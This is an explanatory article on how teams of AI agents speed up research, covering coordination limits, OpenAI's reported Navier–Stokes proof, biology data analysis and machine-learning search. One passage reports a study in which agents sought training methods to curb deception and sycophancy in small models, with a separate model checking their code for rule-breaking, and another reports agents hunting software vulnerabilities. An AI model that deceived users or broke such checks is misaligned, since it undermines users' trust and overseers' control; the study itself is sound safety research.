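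Better models merge more of their work, though not always by cooperating. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents write a fantasy game over 12 hours. None of the teams produced a good game, and the share of proposed changes that reached the main version fell as teams grew. It fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents left most of its 980 proposed changes open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

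### Changes that cancel each other out

Two changes can merge without a conflict and still make the result worse together. For example, two robots may each switch to a route that is shorter on its own but makes them collide. Ilin and Richtárik handle this by dividing the parts of a task into κ groups so that no two parts in the same group affect each other. In every round, each agent proposes a change to its own part, and a program checks how much that change would help. The coordinator then accepts all the useful changes from the group with the largest total gain.

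This guarantees that each round keeps at least 1/κ of the improvement that the agents found. If no part affects any other, κ is 1 and the coordinator can keep every useful change. κ equals the number of agents if every part affects every other, and the coordinator can then accept only one change per round and discards most of the team's work. The same agents could therefore have a λ close to 1 on one task and close to 0 on another.

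The rule is cautious because it separates any parts that might interfere, even when the actual proposals don't. When the coordinator tested combinations of proposals and kept the best combination, the team's search time fell by about 30%.

Looking for security holes in software is among the easiest tasks to divide among agents, because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's find. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects and share what they learned on a forum. They found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens, at a roughly constant rate. Agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside those sections, and excluding those, the two methods found similar numbers per token. Cooperation didn't make the search much less efficient here, or much more. It did lead the agents to different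 places, as the two methods had only 12 finds in common.

### Messages and groupthink

The amount of reading grows faster than the team. If every agent posts one note and every other agent reads it, a team of N agents must read notes N × (N − 1) times. Agensh limits most notes to 100 characters, or about 25 tokens. At that length, one round of notes requires about 400,000 tokens of reading for a team of 128 and about 26 million for a team of 1,024, so a team eight times larger does about 64 times as much reading. Agensh therefore tells workers to use the coordination tools only for information that matters greatly to others.

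In Avalon-M1, agents can mute a channel or receive only the first words of each post. They also developed a hierarchy during training. In software-building tasks, the share of hired agents with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and the leads took over passing information around. A hierarchy reduces how much agents have to read, but it makes the lead a bottleneck again.

More communication doesn't always lead to better decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, combined with the others', favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, because agents didn't share what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.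 Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly in about 85%.

Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that larger groups can also split into camps. In their Flag Game, each agent sees part of a national flag, and the group must agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, according to the Croatian magazine Mreža's report *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

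In research, agents may build on another agent's false result for hours before one of them notices. To try to prevent this, *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) withholds each result from the agents that need it until a reviewer has accepted it. Each review on the critical path delays the work that follows.

### When one agent does better

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in simulated customer service. In each team, one agent talked to the customer, another worked with the database and a third advised on company policy. Both the single agents and the teams had to stay within a limit on the tokens they wrote. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and type of business, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 points lower.

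Part of that gap comes from a flaw that Yang and Shi acknowledge. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the changes it ordered exactly as written. The task is also poorly suited to a team, because each reply depends on what the customer has just said. Even in the two cases where Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, the team at best tied, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

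They chose those two cases to test a rule from *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Under the rule, a team helps if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often. With the token limit in place, the team lost by 13 and 22 points where the rule predicted it would win. The statistical relationship behind the 45% threshold also disappears under a stricter test that Kim and colleagues ran. The general idea that teams help when a single agent usually fails still fits Agensh, where one agent scored 19% on the five tasks.

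Studies also disagree because they hold different things constant. *PACE* (2026) traces one disagreement to the tasks and to how the researchers counted compute. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same number of steps on programming tasks. Tran and Kiela gave them the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts. With 100 tokens, a debate between agents beat a single agent by about eight points, but both ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent was two to four points ahead.

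Other comparisons at equal cost have mixed results. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent on simulated household tasks, at 73.9%. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a lead agent with workers beat a single agent with the same dollar budget on three of four kinds of task. The single agent could keep revising its answer until the money ran out.

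Comparing systems at equal cost is a harsh test of teams, which are meant to save time, but teams can also be slower. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench and let each system decide when it was done. Teams scored higher than single agents but took longer, from 1.4 to 3.1 times as long in the versions where the lead kept working alongside its workers. A single agent probably finishes earlier partly because it gives up earlier. Zhan and colleagues had to keep prompting their single agent to look for more work because it rarely used the full six hours. A proper test of speed measures how long each system takes to reach the same score, as in the pandoc comparison.

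How well agents work together depends heavily on their training. The Avalon-M1 model did better as a company than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, though not on the programming ones. Its average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same company structure, each did worse than alone on 12 of the 16. According to Understanding AI, Brown said that OpenAI's earlier models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared goals. If such training continues to improve cooperation, today's estimates of λ will be too low for future teams.

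### Speed or a new kind of ability?

Zhan and colleagues call the number of agents "a new scaling dimension", and some researchers at OpenAI speak of a new scaling law. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagreed in an October 2026 article. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they add little intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows gains that are at best logarithmic, like those from longer thinking. He adds that there have been few experiments and that he may have to revise his view.

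Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 support him. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card (the report Anthropic publishes with a new model) shows the largest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller ones after that. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up given more time. Avalon-M1 shows much the same pattern at a smaller scale. A single agent that thought for longer recovered about four fifths of the company's advantage. Brown, too, gave most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof to the model and less than 10% to the multi-agent method.

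The strongest evidence on the other side is a paper that researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, released on 17 September 2026. Understanding AI reports that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and computing. The team completed one task that the single agents did not. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, as they can in much of AI research. The paper covers only a few examples, so it's too early to say how general the result is.

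A single agent with more time may also be too weak a baseline. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared three ways to use 12 agent-hours on a machine-learning task. One agent working for 12 hours scored 52.7 on average, hardly more than the 52.0 it had after six. A team of two scored 57.4 in six hours, but the better of two agents that worked separately for six hours scored 57.6. The team therefore beat the single agent because it had a second attempt, and the two agents gained nothing by talking to each other.

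With ten times the budget, teams of two scored 75.5 and separate agents scored 71.4. However, the comparison is based on ten team runs, and when the same data is smoothed, the separate agents lead by 71.6 to 69.8.

Some of the disagreement between Naam and the Agensh team comes from measuring different things. Suppose that a single agent's score rises by b points each time it works ten times as long, like the curves for longer thinking. If N agents are N^λ times as fast as one, then in a fixed time they gain

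b × λ × log₁₀(N)

points over a single agent. With λ = 0.6, a thousand agents are 63 times as fast. If b is 5, they score only nine points higher. Someone who measures time sees a very large effect and someone who measures scores sees a small one, although both are looking at the same team. The formula also produces exactly the logarithmic gains that Naam describes, without any limit on what a team can do. Nine points on a benchmark may not matter much, but a 63-fold speed-up matters a great deal to somebody with one hard problem and a deadline.

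An experiment to test whether teams can do something new would need at least three groups using the same model: a team, an equal number of agents working separately with a verifier to pick the best result, and a single agent that continues until its score stops rising. If the single agent eventually catches up, the team has only saved time. If the separate agents do as well as the team, the gain comes from extra attempts. Cooperation has added a new ability only if both level off below the team's score. Each group would need many runs, since a difference of a few points across ten runs can be luck.

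Nobody can compare the largest teams with a single agent, because the single agent would take too long. At λ = 0.5, it would need 100 days to match what 10,000 agents do in a day. Comparing 10,000 agents with 1,000 would be more practical, but Brown said that OpenAI had not done this for the Navier–Stokes problem because runs of this size cost so much. He thought it possible that 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well.

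## What has been achieved in mathematics in days?

In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. Mathematicians had worked on the question for some 90 years. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. These are the clearest examples so far of long research done in a short time, though mathematics is also the field best suited to it.

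### Why mathematics is the most favourable case

Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, so faster thinking shortens nearly the whole job. Noam Brown discussed this with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Noam Brown*, 2026). According to 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown thinks mathematics is limited almost entirely by thinking, while machine-learning researchers also have to train models and wait for the results.

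Mathematics also has an unusually good verifier. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Thousands of attempts can therefore fail as long as one succeeds. Agents can also build on each other's results without passing on mistakes if they write those results in Lean.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the Lean definition of a "smooth force" were too loose, the program would accept a valid proof of an easier statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes confirming that the statement is right as the crucial check that people still have to make.

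Some mathematical work has no such check. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, argues that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field, but calls the landscape within mathematics "jagged". The interview also covers conceptual breakthroughs, whose value can take a century to become clear. A computer that can confirm a theorem today still can't test whether a new definition will be useful in 2100.

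### What the agents proved

With viscosity set to 1, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, and Δu represents viscosity, which smooths out differences in velocity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time.

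In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A proof of statement A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while a proof of C or D would show that it breaks down under some smooth force.

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, a smooth force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex that contracts and stretches into a thin strand. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its total energy stays finite.

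Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have written a longer and more readable account of the proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they construct the shrinking vortex. The vortex does not satisfy the equations by itself, and the remainder grows without limit as the vortex shrinks. Balancing the remainder directly would take a force that also becomes infinite, but the problem allows only smooth forces.

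Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, cancel this remainder with pulses, small and rapid ripples in a ring around the core. A ripple's velocity averages out to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on the product of two velocities. If both rise and fall together, the product doesn't average out to zero, just as the average of cos² is one half. The pulses can therefore supply the missing momentum. They introduce smaller errors of their own, and repeated rounds of correction shrink these until what remains can serve as the smooth force. In the finished solution, which breaks down at time 1, the top speed is at least

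c × (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2)

where c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time falls to a hundredth of what it was, this bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

The structure of the proof suggests how far a team could divide the work. Anyone who accepts a list of properties from Part I can read Part II on its own, so once that list exists, two groups can work on the two halves at the same time. But one property on the list, a condition on the vortex's stress and shear, comes from what the pulses can cancel. Somebody had to understand the pulses, or guess the condition, before knowing which vortex to look for. OpenAI's papers describe no method, as *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out, so it is unclear how the agents did this.

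The same paper treats the unforced problem, statements A and B, as still open. The breakdown also depends on what kind of smooth force is allowed. An analytic force is smooth in a stricter sense, because its values in any small region determine it everywhere. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies flows resembling OpenAI's under analytic forces, and Lei and Ren cite a proof that a class of such flows stays smooth. Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the result doesn't affect practical uses of the equations, such as aircraft design and weather forecasting.

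### How the run went

The fullest account of the run is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try the model on the six that were still open and some other problems. Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

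OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Each group received a particular version of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on versions A and B and others on C and D.

The list also included problems that OpenAI considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a frictionless fluid can break down even without an outside force, which surprised OpenAI's researchers.

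The researchers now judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems and gave them the Euler proof to work from. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a similar order helped in much smaller tests, where chains of thought did better if they ran separately for a while before notes were shared between them.

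The successful group of about 10,000 agents had received such prompts. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The work took about four and a half days from the first prompt to a verified proof.

The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, recognised the value of the Euler result and decided when the groups should share ideas. OpenAI has not described a run without these interventions, so we can't tell how much time the interventions saved.

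### Where the speed came from

Agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them ran for the whole 88 hours, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second. That is close to the median speed of 35 tokens per second among companies selling access to DeepSeek R1. So the speed came from running many agents at once, each at about the usual commercial speed.

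The team of agents probably did not run at full size throughout. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI scaled the effort up from roughly 100 agents, and the big move to Navier–Stokes came only after the Euler proof. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, about 38 hours remained after they finished. To write all 130 billion tokens in that time, each of 10,000 agents would have to write 95 tokens per second, only a fifth of the speed TileRT reached with a single chain.

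The table estimates how long one agent would have needed for each proof. The estimates use Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the parallelisation exponent λ and assume that all agents ran from start to finish.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wall-clock time | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| Total agent time | 7 months | 100 years |
| One agent, λ = 0.5 | 3 weeks | 1 year |
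| One agent, λ = 0.7 | 7 weeks | 6 years |

The Navier–Stokes column is the less certain of the two. Nobody has measured λ for a team of 10,000, and if the team was at full size for only 38 hours, the estimates for one agent fall to between five months and under three years. The calculation also treats the model as fixed, although OpenAI replaced it partway through. Finally, it assumes that one agent would succeed if it kept going, but in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, most failed attempts at advanced mathematics ended with the model repeating itself.

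The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. For a team of 10,000 over the full 88 hours, that is 270 messages per agent, or one every 20 minutes. They wrote about 48,000 tokens per message, so they evidently spent most of their effort on their own work. But a message can have many readers, and OpenAI hasn't published how much the agents read.

许 reports that Dwarkesh Patel converted the 130 billion tokens into about 4,000 years of one person's thought, which is equivalent to thinking one token per second day and night. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, the total is nearly 11,000 years. The tokens include duplicated work, dead ends and everything the agents wrote to coordinate, so neither figure is an estimate of how long a mathematician would have needed. 许 also warns against reading the 4,000 years as a speedup in research.

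### How much of the credit belongs to the team

As Understanding AI reported, Brown gives most of the credit to the model and thinks that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, a team of 1,000 would have taken three to five times as long, about 12 to 18 days, and used a third to a half as much total agent time. That would still be fast for a problem this old. A single agent would have needed a year or more, and OpenAI would have had a better model to give the problem to long before it finished. Brown may well be right that the model's ability made the proof possible, but the proof would not have arrived that week without a team.

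The result came earlier than Brown had expected. According to 许's summary of his reasoning, the time a human mathematician needs for the problems models can solve has grown about tenfold a year. It rose from five seconds to one minute, then to ten minutes for the AIME exam and 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that trend, Brown expected a model to solve a Millennium Prize Problem around 2028.

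Another tenfold increase from 100 minutes would reach only about 17 hours of a mathematician's time. Either the new model was far ahead of the trend, or version C of the problem was closer to being solved than its reputation suggested. The earlier work on fluid equations makes the second explanation at least partly plausible.

### The years of work behind the 88 hours

Much of that earlier work came from Diego Córdoba in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers in the area were using computer simulations to look for breakdowns, but in his 2021 dissertation Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct them by hand, stacking an infinite series of well-behaved flows. By 2023 the pair had constructed a breakdown of the Euler equations, but only with a force too rough to meet the Millennium standard. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their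 work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had started using the same approach about a year earlier with the help of several AI models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they found a breakdown of the Euler equations. Quanta Magazine reports that they had verified a proof in Lean by 22 August. Their result relies on a smooth external force, which OpenAI's Euler result does not use.

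The rumour that prompted OpenAI's run turned out to be about this work, though the pair had not solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour that a bug exists can be enough for someone else to find it with agents. A laboratory that believes a problem is within reach knows where to spend its money, which can save time before any agent starts.

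Buckmaster and Alpöge had entered all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. He said he was making no accusation. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, pushed to exclude Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

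OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but conceded that it could not rule this out.

The published mathematics counts against direct copying. The two Euler results are different theorems, and Lei and Ren describe different mechanisms behind them. The constructions by Buckmaster, Alpöge and their predecessors amplify ever finer layers of flow, while OpenAI's construction uses pulses to support a collapsing vortex. But comparing the proofs can't show what a model learned in training. If the drafts did help, the apparent 88 hours of research also drew on a year of work by two mathematicians.

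### What it cost

OpenAI told reporters that solving the problem cost millions of dollars, and Bubeck put it at several million. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per hour of agent time. The internal model may cost more or less to run, and the calculation excludes the text the agents read.

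At Erdil's $1.10 per million tokens, the same output would have cost $143,000, a 45-fold difference. His figure covers only chip rental for a smaller model, so a frontier research budget based on the lowest estimates could be far too low.

The Euler proof was probably far cheaper. If its 100 agents also wrote 41 tokens per second each, they produced about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, which would cost $37,000 at Astra's price. A university department could find that much money for a problem it cared about, though it couldn't buy access to this model. More than half of the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's bill went to work other than Navier–Stokes, including problems on which OpenAI has announced nothing.

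### How far people have checked the proof

The Lean check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but the written proof is 166 pages long, and Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that mathematicians were still working through it. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) reported that there was still no refereed independent verification on 12 September.

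The two papers by Lei and Ren are the strongest sign of progress since then. Part I appeared later in September and Part II in November, and together they run to over 280 pages, considerably more than the original. Lei and Ren claim no new mathematics of their own, but they explain the core of the vortex with a new model and simplify how the pulses and the pressure enter the argument. Specialists who rebuild a proof in this much detail have a good chance of finding any serious error, and Lei and Ren call the result "a major advance". Still, an exposition isn't a referee's report, and they worked from OpenAI's manuscript.

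*Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), an October paper on fluid flow through porous material, cites both the manuscript of the Euler proof and a separate exposition of it.

Formal recognition will take much longer. Before awarding its prize, the Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

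Finding the Navier–Stokes proof took four days, but writing a readable account took about two months. Part of the delay comes from how models write. Buckmaster called the first machine-generated proof he received from Alpöge the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised for publishing one of their three papers as "AI slop".

### Hundreds more results, and the failures

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). In *AI #190*, the newsletter writer thezvi described this as dumping solutions to hundreds of problems. OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, so all of this work took less than six weeks.

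One manuscript claims to rule out some locations for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread. Another claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, for one special class of geometric objects. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in those that don't. Mathematicians therefore still need to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Even when Lean has approved a proof, someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and judge whether the result is interesting.

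Finished manuscripts also don't show how often the model fails. To measure that, someone has to choose the problems and set a budget in advance, then count every attempt. Epoch AI does this with its FrontierMath Erdős set, which allows $300 or 72 hours per problem, and many attempts fail.

The two kinds of evidence are hard to compare because their budgets differ so much. At Astra's public price, $300 buys six million output tokens, less than half of what each of the 10,000 agents wrote on average. A system that fails within that limit might succeed with a thousand times the budget. But few open problems will ever get several million dollars' worth of computation, so the smaller budget is the more realistic test for most of them.

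## What happens when the research needs data or experiments?

Mathematicians can settle a question by thinking, but most researchers also have to collect data, train a model or run an experiment. Agents have done what may be months of data analysis in half an hour. In machine learning, they have beaten experienced researchers' ideas within hours when a program could score each attempt quickly. They have done much worse on research questions without such a score. In biology, laboratory work still takes about as long as before.

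### Nearly 2,000 genes in 32 minutes

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the biomedical institute Scripps Research described how nearly 2,000 AI agents had interpreted data from mouse brains. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* begins with the possibility of finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months".

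The data already existed. In *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt genes in mice and measured, cell by cell, how the activity of other genes changed. Their atlas covers 1,947 disease-related genes and over 7.7 million cells from 74 mice, according to Orelli (2026), in *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*.

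IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the design. Each agent examined how cells had responded to the disruption of one gene, then searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers combined the agents' reports into a "Reasoning Atlas", which links genes, cell responses, papers and possible mechanisms. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's reasoning model for biology and drug research.

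The agents reproduced some findings from earlier studies and suggested new leads. For example, disrupting the gene Tsc2 in some neurons of the cerebellum changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons. Disrupting Tsc1, which works with Tsc2 to control cell growth, did not have the same effect. Disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to neurodegenerative disease, increased the activity of genes that help make cholesterol. The agents connected this with published work on faulty cholesterol transport and raised the possibility that it contributes to the disease.

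PerturbAI estimates that people working through the genes one after another would have needed between several months and a year. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* points out that no human team did the work for comparison. At 2,000 working hours a year, a person would have about an hour per gene if the work took a year, and 15 minutes if it took three months. Each agent had at most 32 minutes. A single agent may therefore have been no faster than the person in the estimate, and nearly all the speed may have come from running so many agents at once. They could run in parallel because analysing one gene didn't require the results on another.

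The researchers also had biologists compare 20 pairs of reports, one from the team and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. The biologists preferred the team's report in 75% of their reviews and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest ties. They considered novelty, evidence, confidence and whether a lead deserved follow-up, but they could still have preferred a report that was wrong. In the largest test, the team cited over 700 papers and the single agent only 11. This suggests that the team searched more widely, though a long list of references can also make a weak explanation look well supported.

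### What the 32 minutes leave out

menow.fr's *Des milliers d’agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris* separates producing the data, interpreting them and testing the explanations. The agents sped up only the interpretation. Producing the atlas took months, and researchers still have to test the leads in the laboratory. The preprint had also not been through peer review when OpenAI announced the results.

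If producing the data takes six months, interpreting them takes another six and testing the best leads takes a year, the project lasts two years. Cutting the interpretation to 32 minutes leaves 18 months, so the whole project runs 1.33 times as fast. (These durations are invented, since nobody has published a timetable for the testing.)

The atlas also limits which questions the agents can answer. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, notes that the atlas focuses on neurons during adolescence, and suggests that researchers might extend the work to other kinds of brain cell and to ageing animals to study Alzheimer's. Thinking faster won't supply these new measurements, and researchers can't take the ones in ageing animals until the mice grow old.

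### Searches that end in a laboratory

Anthropic used a similar division of labour to look for unknown enzyme systems. 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) reports that 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected over 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. An agent found an unknown gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one enzyme, an arrangement like that of bacterial CRISPR.

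The agents used 210 million tokens, or about 221,000 each. Each agent averaged about three tokens per second over the 21 hours, compared with 41 for the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Either many agents ran for only part of that time, or they spent most of it waiting for searches and other programs. Faster chips would have shortened such a run much less than they would shorten work on a proof.

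Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work by hand. They found that cells produce short RNAs from the repeats, but they don't yet know what the system does or whether it can cut or copy DNA. The enzyme wasn't entirely new. Related ones had appeared in earlier research, according to 爱范儿, but nobody had noticed the gene and the repeats beside it.

Another project produced designs that succeeded in laboratory tests. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, in which AI agents with roles such as biologist and chemist designed proteins to bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They chose nanobodies, which are smaller than antibodies and easier to design on a computer. The planning took one or two hours of discussion and the whole design process took a few days, compared with weeks or months for a human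 researcher. Scientists at the research institute Biohub then tested the 92 designs. Several looked promising, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. But the agents had no information about the laboratory's equipment, so the scientists had to decide which suggestions were practical.

A robot can do some of the physical work in an experiment without shortening the wait for results. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, drawing on a Wired report, describes an experiment at Exin Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in San Francisco. An agent chose one of 19 gene therapies for a mouse with epilepsy, used published papers to pick the injection site and controlled the needle. A human surgeon had already opened the skull. The injection took about five minutes, but the company was still assessing whether the treatment had reduced the seizures.

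Researchers can sometimes use existing records to check an idea without new experiments. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports on another Stanford system, with 37,000 agents, that catalogued about 50,000 past clinical trials in less than a week. It found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market when their target gene was active mainly in particular cell types and behaved like an on-off switch. The agents also proposed a lung cancer therapy using only information from before January 2025, and a drug company later pursued the same broad approach. One match is encouraging but doesn't show how often the system's proposals are right. The Stanford team plans to test other targets in the laboratory to find out.

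### Machine learning with a score after every run

Many machine-learning experiments need no laboratory, and a small model can finish training in minutes. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Training time and model quality can be measured automatically, so an agent can tell after each run whether a change helped. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try different ways of training such a model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this project among those where agents have reportedly beaten people, although Prime Intellect set the human baseline itself.

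In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same kind of loop for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or going along with their mistaken beliefs.

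For each kind of behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A separate model checked the code for rule-breaking, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on.

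For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, for example, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. The mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by doing very well on one and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly weakened a model's general abilities.

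For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten kinds of behaviour. The agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no acceptable human idea had scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The agents had many more attempts than the people. The five agents tested roughly 150 methods per behaviour, or one per agent about every 96 minutes if they used the full 48 hours. At that pace, they would have tested about 20 methods in 6.4 hours. The people had supplied an average of about four ideas per behaviour and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They add that picking the best of 150 noisy scores makes the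 agents' result look somewhat better than it is.

Even so, cheap attempts are an advantage. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training. The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea brought no further gain.

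If each round took 96 minutes, training accounted for about a third of that time. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would make the search at most 3.2 times as fast, and scoring time would lower that limit. More chips could run all 150 methods at once, but then no method could build on another's results.

### Research questions without a score

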